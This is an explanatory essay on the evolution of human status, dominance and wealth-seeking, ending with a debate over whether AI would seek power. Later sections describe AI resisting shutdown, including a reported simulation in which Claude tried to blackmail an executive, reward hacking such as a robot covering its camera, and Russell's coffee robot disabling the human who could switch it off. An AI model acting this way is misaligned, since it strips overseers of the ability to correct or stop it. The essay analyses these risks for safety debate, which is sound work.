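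Those figures account for people's tendency to look at whoever is talking or sitting in the middle. Without that adjustment, dominance had more than twice the effect of prestige, partly because the people viewers saw as dominant talked much more. The results agree with the theory's prediction that people watch both kinds of high-ranking individual. They do not show whether viewers watched them for different reasons, such as to learn from prestigious people and to monitor dominant ones. The experiment also could not test whether people avoid a dominant person's eyes, because a person in a recording cannot stare back.

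### Does intimidation earn status?

Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980, was known for humiliating his employees. When they challenged him, he liked to remind them that his name was on the building. Cheng and colleagues use him as an example of rising through dominance. But he also revived the company, and thousands of people depended on it for their wages. His employees may have deferred to him because they feared him, because he was useful to them, or both.

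This difficulty is central to a dispute over whether intimidation alone gives people status. According to one evolutionary account, people reach high status only through competence. Fighting, arguing and outmanoeuvring rivals all take skill, so a dominant person is competent at something, and others may admire him for it. Monkeys and apes also seem to be attracted to high-ranking members of their groups, who can be useful allies. In this account, human admiration for experts grew out of that attraction when culture created many new things to be good at. Prestige would then have begun before human culture, contrary to the information-goods theory. The account is based on comparisons between species, which do not measure how much status intimidation adds.

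Durkee, Lukaszewski and Buss (2020), in *Psychological foundations of human status allocation*, tried to separate the effects of usefulness and harm on status. They used 240 traits, actions and events, such as being physically strong, doing work for charity or being nasty to others. In 14 countries, 2,751 people had rated how much each would raise or lower a man's or a woman's status in the eyes of peers. The researchers then asked Americans, who did not know that the study concerned status, to rate the same items. Some judged how likely a person fitting each description was to be *able* to benefit others, and some how likely the person was to be *willing*. Other raters judged the person's ability to harm others or willingness to use aggression and intimidation.

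Each of the four qualities, considered separately, correlated with higher status. But the qualities also correlated with one another, because traits such as strength can be used to help or to hurt. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each quality was related to status when the other three were held constant.

| Quality | Effect on status |
|---|---|
| Ability and willingness to benefit others | 0.28 to 0.60 |
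| Ability to harm others | 0.11 for men, 0.06 for women |
| Willingness to harm others | 0.06 for men, −0.01 for women |

An effect of 0.11 means that people one standard deviation higher in the ability to harm had about a tenth of a standard deviation more status. This was the only estimate for harm that was clearly above zero. Durkee and colleagues concluded that harming others does not reliably raise a person's status unless it also creates benefits. For example, a strong man may gain status by defending his village, but not by robbing it.

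Their study and the moon experiment measured different things, so the results may be compatible even though they seem to conflict. Durkee and colleagues asked people what would improve someone's "status and reputation", whereas Cheng and colleagues measured who had influence. A bully who gets his way while everyone thinks less of him would be low in status by the first measure and influential by the second. Durkee and colleagues' ratings by country also came mostly from college students, and only Americans judged which traits were useful or harmful. A trait that Americans see as merely aggressive may seem protective to people elsewhere.

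The dominance scales are another weak point. Durkee and colleagues note that the scales include items, such as trying to control others rather than being controlled by them, that could describe a helpful leader as well as a bully. *Whither dominance* reports that many scales labelled "dominance", "leadership" or "assertiveness" may measure the same thing. Defenders of the two routes reply that careful measurement still distinguishes them. A recent review, *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, finds that dominance and prestige were distinct in every study that measured both and tried to separate overlapping ideas of high status.

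Influence can also shift over time. Cheng describes a study that followed student project teams for four months. Dominant members had considerable influence when the teams formed, but they had lost this advantage by about the fourth week, even though their teammates still considered them dominant. Prestigious members gained influence over the same period. Students have little power to punish one another, however, so a dominant manager who can dismiss people might keep influence for much longer.

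Zeng and colleagues argue that dominance still matters, though they accept that norms and coalitions limit what people can achieve by coercion alone. They describe three situations in which one person is likely to have both dominance and prestige. First, institutions give some people authority over others, which tends to bring out dominance. Second, traits that make someone formidable can also benefit the group, as when a strong man protects it. Third, people may mistake signs of dominance for signs of skill, as when they take a loud, confident speaker for an expert.

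According to *Rebels with a cause*, dominance helps people seize influence, but others are usually reluctant to grant it to them. People seem less reluctant during economic uncertainty and conflict between groups, when a forceful leader may look more useful.

Most of this evidence is compatible with the view that intimidation can win compliance, especially at first or when people cannot easily refuse, but that being useful wins longer-lasting support. The main disagreement left is whether compliance should count as status. A feared boss has plenty of status if the word means the influence and deference someone receives, but he may have very little if it means a good reputation. How long pure intimidation can last in groups whose members cannot leave is a factual question, but surveys and studies of student teams are poorly suited to answering it.

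### How foragers restrain would-be rulers

A dominant person has to worry about everyone below him acting together. Other primates sometimes form alliances against an alpha, but Cheng argues that human alliances are larger, last longer and work better. Language lets people plan in secret, and weapons let even a weak person kill a strong one.

Acting together is still difficult. Everyone benefits if the bully loses power, but whoever confronts him first may get hurt, so each person would prefer someone else to do it. The bully can also use his allies against dissenters, withhold information or set the others against one another.

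In 1993 the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that many small societies had solved this problem through what he called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, in which a united majority keeps down anyone who tries to rule it. In his view, members of these societies still want power and status, so the majority has to stay vigilant.

Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, studied how people maintain equality in four African groups that traditionally lived by hunting and gathering: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo, the San of southern Africa, and the Okiek of Kenya and Tanzania. They searched a large database of anthropologists' accounts, found 666 relevant paragraphs and kept the 543 that mentioned at least one way of promoting or undermining equality. These ways fell into six categories: moving camp, open access to resources, sharing, leaders without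 power to command, decisions by consensus, and social pressure.

The accounts contain many examples of people preventing others from placing themselves above the group. A successful hunter among the !Xun, a San people, may stop hunting for a while so that other men can have the attention. The !Xun use their word for "chief" as an insult. An Mbuti man who deals with neighbouring villagers on behalf of his group may look like a chief to the villagers, but at home he is little more than a messenger, and often the camp clown. If he tries to use his position to gain power, the others ridicule, replace or ostracise him.

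Sharing rules also reduce the advantage of being skilled. Among the !Xun, the person who lent the arrow may have the job of dividing the meat, even if someone else killed the animal. The job is unenviable because people often quarrel over whether the shares were fair. Anyone who refuses to share becomes known as stingy and faces repeated demands. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* suggests that such practices may weaken the effects of a man's hunting reputation on his health and reproduction.

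People who dislike a domineering leader can move to another camp. This limits what anyone can demand, as it does in animal groups whose subordinates can leave. Frequent moves also discourage people from accumulating possessions, because they have to carry them. After some !Xun groups settled in one place, they began to store food and compete over territory, and they developed larger differences in wealth and more centralised leadership.

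The Okiek are less equal than the other three groups. Their families own beehives and the rights to certain products of the land, and sons inherit both. Only 5 per cent of the paragraphs about the Okiek mentioned moving as a way of maintaining equality, compared with 48 per cent for the Hadza. These percentages reflect what anthropologists chose to write about, so they are a poor measure of how often people moved. But they fit a much earlier proposal by anthropologists that equality is harder to maintain where people invest in property that benefits them later.

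Prestige attracts much less resistance than dominance because people can usually gain more from a skilled hunter or healer than from a bully. But Cheng finds that people resent prestige when they consider it undeserved or when the person's success doesn't benefit others. Elected leaders among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon have high standing but take no larger share of what their groups produce.

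### Were early humans egalitarian?

Humans may have lived this way for most of their history. In 1991 the anthropologist Bruce Knauft proposed that human hierarchy had followed a U-shaped path: our ape-like ancestors had steep hierarchies, later hunter-gatherers lived as near equals for a very long time, and steep hierarchies returned in recent millennia. If so, people had a long time to evolve a dislike of domination.

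The evidence that early foragers were egalitarian is weaker than it looks. Many recent foragers live on poor land that farmers did not want and trade with farming neighbours, so their societies may differ considerably from earlier ones. Other foragers have lived in permanent settlements, stored food and had marked differences in rank. In *Fiercely Egalitarian*, Thomson and colleagues sampled paragraphs about status from a database covering 73 hunter-gatherer cultures. Of the 400 they read, more described some form of hierarchy than equality, although they warn that their search terms may have skewed the sample. They then studied African groups, partly because those were among the most consistently egalitarian. Their results therefore show how people can maintain equality, but not how common equality was.

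Most of the archaeological evidence that critics cite for inequality among foragers comes from the past 20,000 years. It shows that hierarchy could arise without farming, but it doesn't establish how people lived 100,000 years ago. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow went further and doubted that "egalitarian society" had a clear meaning.

In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) agree that no society is equal in every respect. They found that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven areas: physical abilities and skills, social connections, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, property and land, and reproduction. They want to keep the term but redefine it. On their definition, a society is egalitarian when circumstances allow most people to secure their own resources, status and autonomy. This depends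 on whether people can stop others from controlling them, which they may do without caring much about equality for its own sake.

An experiment with the Hadza supports the idea that self-interest explains much of their sharing. In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) found that Hadza participants objected to inequality mainly when they had less than others. If a general love of fairness explained their sharing, they should also have objected when they had more. In an interview for PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, Stibbard-Hawkes stressed that the Hadza do give away much of the food they obtain, and that the outcome is more equal than in many market economies. He does not think they are more or less generous than anyone else.

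A society can thus be equal even if its members want food and standing as much as people elsewhere do, as long as each can refuse, leave or find allies. Some people have fewer of these options. In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou argue that favourable circumstances do not give everyone the same opportunities, because social position affects which opportunities a person can use. Among the Hadza, for instance, nearly everyone in camp gets some meat from a large animal, but only initiated men may share out its most sacred and nutritious parts.

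## Do people have an evolved drive for status and wealth?

The best hunter in a Hadza camp gives away most of his meat, and his neighbours can move elsewhere if he starts giving orders. If people lived like this for most of their history, high status may have added little to anyone's fitness, and a drive to seek it would have been unlikely to spread.

### Did status bring more children?

To test this idea, *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It left out industrial societies because contraception and modern medicine affect how many children people have. The studies measured a man's status by his size, strength, record as a warrior, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. They measured his reproductive success by his marriages and affairs, his wife's age or productivity, or how many children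 he had and how many survived.

The overall correlation was 0.19, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.31. Status would therefore account for about 4 per cent of the variation among men. An advantage that small could still spread a trait over many generations if children inherited some of what had helped their fathers gain status.

The correlation varied little with how people got their food. It was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who tended gardens with simple tools, and 0.18 among farmers with ploughs or draught animals. It was 0.29 among herders, but only 15 results came from herding societies, so the difference could be due to chance. The correlation also varied little with the measure of status used. Status therefore seems to have helped people reproduce about as much among foragers as among farmers, even though foragers are often more equal. *Reproductive inequality in humans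 and other mammals* similarly found that, across 90 human populations, how unequally people reproduced varied little with how they made a living.

Marriage customs mattered more. In societies where some men had several wives, the correlation between a man's status and his number of surviving children was 0.30, compared with 0.19 in monogamous societies. Status was also more closely related to how many mates and children a man had than to whether his children survived. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that men's status-seeking evolved more to win mates than to help raise children.

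The link between male status and reproduction is much stronger in other primates. Male rank and mating success correlated at about 0.66 across the primate studies examined, though a mating does not always produce offspring. Human subordinates can band together against a dominant man, women have more say in whom they marry, and even powerful men depend on others for food.

One weakness of these results is that only political influence comes close to measuring status itself. A strong man may have more children because he is healthy, whether or not anyone defers to him. Research on the Tsimane, who hunt and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, measured status more directly. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that dominant and prestigious men both had more children within marriage and more affairs, but that only prestigious men's children were less likely to die. People did not give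 high-status men extra food. According to UC Santa Barbara, whose anthropologists did the research, the men benefited mainly by marrying younger wives and recruiting allies.

There is much less evidence on women. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) notes that research in small-scale societies has almost exclusively studied men's status, although newer work suggests that women's status has similar effects on fitness. The Tsimane researchers describe competition for status among women as less overt but equally important. High-ranking females in other social mammals usually reproduce more successfully, so a similar link in women would be unsurprising.

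In rich countries, wealthier men have only modestly more children, largely because poor men are more likely to have none. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that researchers in these countries often count a man's sexual partners instead of his children, because contraception has weakened the link between sex and reproduction. They assume that men with more partners had more children in the past. A drive can outlast the conditions that favoured it, as sexual desire has. A banker who wants a promotion and no children could still have an evolved drive for status, but we cannot tell from his ambition alone.

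### What neighbours give to people they respect or fear

Researchers can also measure the effects of status without waiting to count people's descendants. Redhead and colleagues studied 496 people in four rural Colombian communities. They asked everyone which of their neighbours were prestigious, dominant, trustworthy or frightening, among other things, and then had them play three games with coins. Players could give coins to neighbours, take coins from them, or pay to reduce what a neighbour had. The neighbours did not learn who had made each choice, so players could punish someone they feared without risking revenge.

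Players were more likely to give coins to people they considered prestigious, and less likely to take coins from them or punish them. They also liked and trusted these people more. In three of the four communities, players were somewhat more likely to befriend and give coins to people they considered dominant, perhaps because a friend with authority is useful. But they also feared and distrusted dominant people more and were more likely to punish them. Over the three games, other players' choices tended to leave people considered prestigious with more coins and people considered dominant with fewer. Most of these patterns held among both women and men.

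The secrecy of the games probably made dominance look less profitable than it is. In daily life, people may leave a frightening man's property alone because he would find out who took it. Punishment was also rare. In the smallest community, 45 people chose it only 17 times in total. The study is stronger evidence that people resent dominance than that dominance is unprofitable.

### Do people want status for its own sake?

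Even if status helped people's ancestors leave more descendants, people today might want it only as a means to other goals. A child could learn that others help and reward popular people, and seek popularity for that reason.

Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed the evidence that the desire goes deeper. By status they meant respect, admiration and voluntary deference, so they left dominance out. They proposed four criteria for a fundamental motive:

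- satisfying it affects people's well-being and health over the long term;
- it leads to many kinds of behaviour in many settings;
- people want its object as an end, and the desire does not derive from some other motive;
- it appears in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

People with higher status in their own groups tend to be happier. In studies of friends, neighbours and colleagues, the relation averaged 0.45 on a scale like that of a correlation. One study followed business students into their first jobs and found that those who gained status became happier, while those who lost it became less happy. Status may not have caused these changes, because cheerful people may earn more respect, and a graduate who finds work that suits her may become both happier and more admired. In an experiment, people who imagined meeting someone of low standing, and so felt higher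 in status themselves, reported greater well-being than people who imagined meeting someone of high standing. The exercise lasted only a few minutes, so it cannot show that status affects well-being in the long term.

The evidence on behaviour is stronger. People give more generously when others are watching, and those who care most about status ask for help less often. Insults make people angrier in public than in private. A study of killings in Detroit found that fatal conflicts between men typically began when one of them saw something trivial, such as whose turn it was at a pool table, as a threat to his standing. In some surveys, people preferred being more attractive than those around them even if it meant being less attractive in absolute terms, but they cared much less about whether their holidays were longer than other people's.

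Not everyone wants to be at the top. In one study, 88 per cent of participants wanted the highest or second-highest rank in a laboratory group. In a separate study of groups that people belonged to, such as workplaces and sports teams, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top. According to Anderson and colleagues, people chose lower ranks because they believed the group expected them to. If so, these people may want status but hold back, as a weaker animal does in a contest it would probably lose.

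It is harder to show that people want status for its own sake. Anderson and colleagues mainly considered whether the desire for status comes from a desire to belong. In a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, those who felt respected were happier, and their sense of belonging did not explain the difference. People also try not to look easily persuaded in front of others, although agreeing would probably make them better liked. People therefore seem to want status for more than the acceptance it brings.

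But the desire for status might still derive from other wants. The review lists influence, privileges and access to scarce resources among the rewards of status, and acknowledges that people could pursue it for these rewards even without an evolved motive. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a more impressive job title. This could reflect a preference for status over money, or an expectation that a better title would bring a higher salary in the next job. The same problem arises with the warehouse agent, whose request for spare processors could come from prudence or from a drive. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to offer people status that could bring nothing else, and make sure they believed this.

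The 123-country survey also provides the broadest evidence that the desire is universal, since respect was associated with happiness in every region. However, it asked whether people had been treated with respect and felt proud of something. Everyone in a village can be treated with respect even though they can't all have high rank, so the survey is stronger evidence that people widely want respect than that they want to rank above others.

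### Family usually comes first

When people rank their goals, status seldom comes first. *Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2020) reports that 3,214 adults ranked ten goals by their importance in their current lives. They most often ranked keeping a partner or caring for family first. The participants were 47 years old on average and interested in life coaching, so they were not typical, but broader samples gave similar results.

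For *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (2022), Pick, Ko and colleagues asked 15,915 people how far they agreed with statements such as "It's important to me that others respect my rank or position". The table gives average scores out of 7 for four countries.

| | Status | Keeping a partner | Caring for family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 4.41 | 5.80 | 5.57 |
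| Brazil | 4.27 | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| China | 5.08 | 5.64 | 5.90 |
| Germany | 4.27 | 5.93 | 5.48 |

Only people in relationships answered the questions about keeping a partner. Most respondents were young, and many were students, so one might have expected them to care more about status and less about family than older people do.

People may understate how much they want status, since admitting it can sound vain. Ko and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the answers were anonymous and different methods gave similar rankings. The order also changed with the question, and status rose to the top when participants considered what they would be doing if they were fulfilling their potential.

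These surveys are good evidence against the idea that people want status above everything else, but people could still have a drive for status that isn't their strongest. A mother may value her children far above her career and still be hurt when a junior colleague is promoted over her. People can also seek status for their family's sake, as when a father works for a promotion to pay for his daughter's schooling, though status is then an instrumental goal.

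### Hormones and the brain

If people have a drive for status, some mechanism in the body must produce it, and the best-known candidate is the hormone testosterone. In 1990 the biologist John Wingfield and his colleagues proposed the *challenge hypothesis* to explain why testosterone levels vary so much in male birds. Levels rise when males compete for territory or mates and fall when they care for their young, because high testosterone would interfere with parenting.

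Men show some of the same pattern. In many societies their testosterone falls when they become fathers. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that fathers keep seeking status but shift from attracting mates to building social ties. Testosterone can also rise after a provocation. In an American experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe, an assistant bumped into male students and insulted them. Testosterone rose more in southerners than in northerners, probably because southerners had grown up where a man who ignores an insult loses respect. The hormonal response therefore depends partly on what people have learned about status.

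In the experiment on status goods by Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 243 men received either testosterone or a placebo. Those who received testosterone more strongly preferred high-status brands to lower-status brands of similar quality. They also liked products more than the placebo group did when advertisements presented the products as raising status, but not when the advertisements emphasized power or quality. This suggests that testosterone can affect the desire for status separately from the desire for power. But the experiment involved only men and a single dose, and testosterone affects much else in the body, so it is at most one part of the mechanism behind the desire for status.

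Being well thought of also seems to work as a reward. In 2008, Keise Izuma and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they won money in a gambling game and while they read favourable judgements of their character, which they believed came from strangers. Both increased activity in overlapping parts of the striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards. This explains how praise could motivate someone even when it brings no further benefit, but it does not show that the reward is innate. Money produced the same kind of activity, and people learn to value money because of what it buys. They could have learned to value a good reputation in the same way.

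The most detailed evidence about brain circuits comes from mice. In 2017 Tingting Zhou and colleagues placed two mice at opposite ends of a narrow tube, where one had to push the other out or back away. Some cells in the front of the brain became more active when a mouse pushed or resisted. When the researchers stimulated this area with light, a mouse would push harder and usually beat one that normally outranked it. After several such wins, some mice kept their higher rank the next day without further stimulation. Winning had strengthened the connections to this area from the thalamus, which relays signals from deeper in the brain. The effect carried over to a different contest, in which mice competed for a warm corner of a cold cage.

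This mechanism could plausibly explain why winners tend to keep winning. But it controls how hard a mouse tries, and a mouse may push because it wants to get through the tube rather than because it wants rank. The contest also depends on force, so it resembles dominance much more than the prestige of a skilled fisherman. There is no equally detailed account of how the human brain produces a desire for admiration.

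### Why people accumulate wealth

The case for a long evolutionary history is weaker for a drive for wealth than for a drive for status. *Polygyny without wealth* describes people before farming as highly mobile and not accumulating material resources. Social standing could still matter for reproduction. Among the BaYaka, foragers of the Congo basin, men whom others favoured in a gift-giving game were more likely to have several wives.

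Accumulating wealth became more worthwhile when people had goods that they could store, defend and leave to their children. Farming made such goods common, but they existed before it. Some foragers in western North America controlled good fishing places on rivers, which sons could inherit, and salmon caught there could be dried and stored for the winter. Men in those societies were more likely to have several wives.

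Inheritance lets small differences build up over generations. Suppose that families pass on a fraction *b* of any wealth they have above or below the average, and that luck adds new differences with variance *s* in each generation. If *V* is the variance in wealth between families, the next generation's variance is b²V + s. It stops changing when V = b²V + s, which gives

V = s / (1 − b²).

Inequality settles only 4 per cent above the level that luck produces in one generation if families pass on a fifth of an advantage, but at nearly three times that level if they pass on four fifths.

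In 2009 the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and her colleagues used a model of this kind to compare 21 populations. They measured how strongly parents passed on three kinds of wealth: material goods such as land and livestock, bodily qualities and skills such as strength and hunting ability, and social ties. Herders and small-scale farmers passed on much of their wealth and were very unequal, in some cases as unequal as the most unequal modern economies. Foragers and people who tended gardens with simple tools passed on less and were much more equal. Herders can give their animals directly to their children, which hunters can't do with their skill.

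These differences could arise even if foragers and herders had the same desires, because herders have more to gain from saving. Von Rueden and Jaeggi also found that wealth was no more closely related to reproductive success than strength, hunting skill or political influence were. Their results suggest that selection for traits that help people gain status did not increase much after farming began.

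The desire for wealth may therefore come largely from older motives, including security, care for children and status. In studies from England, Denmark and the United States, people were more satisfied when they earned more than their neighbours. If they want money partly for this reason, a rise in everyone's income would satisfy them less than a rise in theirs alone. Unlike an animal's hoard, money does not rot, and a bank balance can grow without becoming harder to guard. A person could therefore keep accumulating money without a separate drive for wealth.

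### What a machine would need

An AI agent could boast, compete or stockpile processors for reasons unrelated to a drive. To have something like the human drive for status, it would need counterparts to most of the following:

- a lasting record of where it stands with particular others, since someone who forgot every encounter could not notice that a rival had overtaken her;
- a mechanism that makes gaining status rewarding and losing it discouraging even when nothing else depends on it, whether engineers built the mechanism on purpose or it arose in some other way;
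- an ability to learn what a group respects and to seek status by whatever means work there, as a person might practise archery in one society and public speaking in another;
- lasting effects of success and failure, so that a win makes it readier to compete next time and a loss makes it more cautious.

A drive for wealth would require less than a drive for status, because the agent would not need to compare itself with anyone. It would only have to find gaining resources rewarding in itself and keep seeking them after it had enough for every task it expected to do.

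## Does an intelligence that never evolved have any reason to dominate?

Natural selection gave people a drive for status, and companies that build AI have no obvious reason to copy it. Several scientists and philosophers conclude that people who fear a power-hungry AI are imagining a machine with human desires. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that such fears "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

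Pinker developed the argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). He notes that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to seize our cattle. Human reasoning comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, he argues, because natural selection is competitive. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

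The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. We easily confuse intelligence with that drive because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank.

The argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal.
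2. Animals and people seek dominance because natural selection favoured those that did.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection. People design them and keep the useful ones.
4. Nothing else about the way people build AI systems would give them a drive to dominate.

If all four premises are true, AI systems will have no drive to dominate, but they might still seek power for some other reason. To rule that out, the argument needs a fifth premise, that only a drive to dominate could lead a system to seek power. Many people who worry about AI accept that it may have no such drive but reject the fifth premise.

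### Clever animals without ambition

The first premise, that intelligence does not by definition imply particular goals, is the least controversial. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020), Pinker told Russell, a computer scientist, that the two of them probably agreed on it. Nick Bostrom, who is much more worried about AI than Pinker, calls a similar idea the *orthogonality thesis*: a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, even one as trivial as making paperclips. If so, intelligence alone would not make an agent ambitious, kind or restrained.

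Pinker seems to forget this when he discusses the danger that an AI might take its instructions too literally, and flood a town because it was told to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argues that a machine smart enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant, because interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. But a con man understands that his victim wants to keep her savings, and he takes them anyway. By Pinker's own reasoning, intelligence would not make a machine want to respect people's wishes, so its designers would have to give it that goal.

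Zador and LeCun use examples from animals to argue that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence.

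Elephants are a good example because males and females probably differ little in intelligence. Hens are the opposite case because they keep strict ranks without being especially clever. But all these animals evolved, so we cannot learn much from them about a mind that didn't evolve.

Pinker's best-known human example is women. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes his suggestion that AI might "naturally develop along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats a version of the remark in an essay for Human Progress, but adds in a footnote that women still want to stay alive and won't let others change their goals. An AI with those two traits would resist being switched off or retrained, which is much of what people fear. Women also compete for status, though often less overtly than men. The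 example is reasonable evidence that high intelligence can exist with little desire for conquest, but an agent can seek power in other ways.

Zador and LeCun also claim that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They give no data, and even if they are right, clever people who avoid public office may seek status elsewhere, as scientists do when they compete for prizes and credit for discoveries. LeCun has compared future AI systems to the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their bosses but mostly don't want their jobs. Some of these staff may hold back because they would lose, since a boss can dismiss an employee who tries to take over, and other people will usually support the boss. Low-ranking baboons likewise hold back when the alpha is healthy. An AI system that could expect to win would not have this reason to hold back.

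### Could anything else produce the drive?

It is easier to show that natural selection produced a trait than to show that nothing else could. Birds evolved flight, and engineers later designed planes to fly. The planes in Pinker's analogy do not hunt cattle because nobody has a use for a plane that does. People might deliberately build a competitive AI if they found one useful, for instance to negotiate against other companies. Training might also make a system competitive without anyone intending it.

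Boudry and Pinker both accept that AI systems would become dangerous if they had to compete and reproduce without human supervision. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry considers an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that competition among companies and militaries already subjects AI to natural selection. Boudry thinks current AI development is closer to domestication. If he is wrong, the third premise fails, and AI systems could acquire selfish drives much as animals did.

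Heylighen gives the most detailed reason to think that AI systems lack the drive. A living body constantly breaks down and has to rebuild itself, a process biologists call *autopoiesis* (Greek for "self-production"). It needs a steady supply of food and energy and must get rid of waste. An organism dies if this flow stops for long, so natural selection eliminated those that did little to maintain it. The survivors have a drive to keep themselves going, which is why some things are good for them and others bad. When they compete for the same supplies, natural selection favours those that take as much as they can and keep rivals away.

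An AI system, by contrast, produces answers for people and does not rebuild its own parts. Engineers provide the electricity and cooling its data centre needs. Heylighen writes that if the electricity failed, the AI would stop without trying to restore the supply. He concludes that AI systems have *acquired preferences*, which they get from their training and their users, but not the *inherent values* that come from having to stay alive. He expects AI to be submissive and flattering because people choose systems that please them.

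Heylighen's account explains why wolves compete for food and calculators do not compete for electricity. But a system may be able to pursue something persistently without having a body to maintain. Stamp collectors, for example, acquire a lasting desire for something that does not help them survive. Heylighen could answer that their hobby draws on older desires, perhaps for status, and that an AI system has none to draw on. He says that a system's acquired preferences do not persist outside its interactions with users the way biological values do. But if an agent kept the same preference in every role and task, it would have a drive by the test used for the warehouse agent, wherever the preference came from.

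The example of the power failure also depends on what the system can do. A chatbot cannot order a generator, but suppose the warehouse agent can. If the agent reads a forecast that a storm is likely to cut the electricity before the next day's schedule is done, it might order one just to avoid finishing the schedule late, without caring about its own survival.

Another difficulty comes from Heylighen's own comparison of reinforcement learning to natural selection. He acknowledges that AI systems sometimes exploit flaws in how developers measure success, which is called *reward hacking*. A cleaning robot that earns reward whenever its camera sees no dirt might learn to cover the camera. Training therefore strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, even if it is not useful to people. Heylighen holds that nothing in the learning algorithms would produce a desire for power. That may be true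 of the algorithms alone, but what an agent learns to want also depends on which behavior earns reward. If agents in training regularly earned more reward by taking control of other agents' resources, they might come to prefer control even though nobody wanted them to.

### The chess engine and the plug

Chess engines have become far stronger than any human player, and they are still just as easy to switch off. Boudry points out that no engine resists being shut down just before checkmate, even though an unplugged engine cannot win. An engine's goal applies only to one game, or even one move, whereas a person's goals persist from one situation to the next.

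Chess engines are good evidence that getting better at a task does not automatically make a system want to survive. But an engine could not protect itself even if doing so would help it win, because it can only choose among legal chess moves and its calculations represent only the board. A programmer could make it much better at chess without giving it any information about being switched off. An agent that manages a company's computers may be able to read a message about its own shutdown and change the settings that control the shutdown, so chess engines provide little evidence about what such an agent would do.

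Boudry realises that future AI systems may have broader aims. He recommends that designers make every goal conditional, so that a system pursues it only while it is running and always accepts new instructions. They could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero. These may be good ideas, but they are ways to prevent resistance, so they do not support the claim that it would never arise.

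They are also harder to apply to a language model than to a chess program. A programmer can write "checkmate" into a chess program as its goal. Developers can tell a language model to accept shutdown and penalise resistance they notice in training, but the model may behave differently in a situation unlike those it trained on. Boudry writes that current language models are indifferent to shutdown. In one simulation, Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it, which Boudry attributes to role-play.

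### A worried writer agrees

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is among the people most worried about AI, but he denied long ago that an AI would automatically have a human love of power. In October 2008 he proposed an evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts people. In his account, a young revolutionary sincerely believes that the old chief is corrupt and that he would rule better himself. Once in charge, he finds that he enjoys power, and it seems right to him to take several wives and favour his own children. He never planned this, but has the disposition because people who behaved this way in the past left more descendants.

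The following day, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky applied the idea to machines. He called the tendency to be corrupted by power "a specific biological adaptation". He wrote that it would no more appear by itself in the code of a Friendly AI than the AI's transistors would start to bleed. By "Friendly AI" he meant one whose designers had succeeded in making it benevolent, so he was not claiming that every AI would be safe.

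Yudkowsky's explanation of why power corrupts people is speculative, and he noted that it would need to change to fit egalitarian hunter-gatherer bands. But his conclusion about AI requires only the weaker claim that corruption by power depends on something particular in the human brain.

Yudkowsky made fun of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists seemed to assume that a creature with entirely different ancestors would find her attractive. Yudkowsky and Pinker agree that people wrongly project human desires onto other minds, but they disagree about whether an AI without those desires would be safe. Yudkowsky fears that such an AI could still seek power, because power would help with almost any goal.

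### The argument about the coffee robot

When LeCun posted the *Scientific American* article on Facebook, the discussion soon turned to the fifth premise. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. A commenter objected that researchers worried about AI expect it to seek power as a means to other goals and do not assume it has a drive for power. For example, an AI whose goal was to make money on the stock market would have reason to resist shutdown, because it could not make money once it was shut down.

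Russell gave a simpler example, a robot that earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 point, the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, and pressing the button loses no points. The robot would earn an average of 0.99 points if it left the button alone and 1 point if it pressed it. A robot that maximises its reward will press the button, even without a survival instinct or a desire for power.

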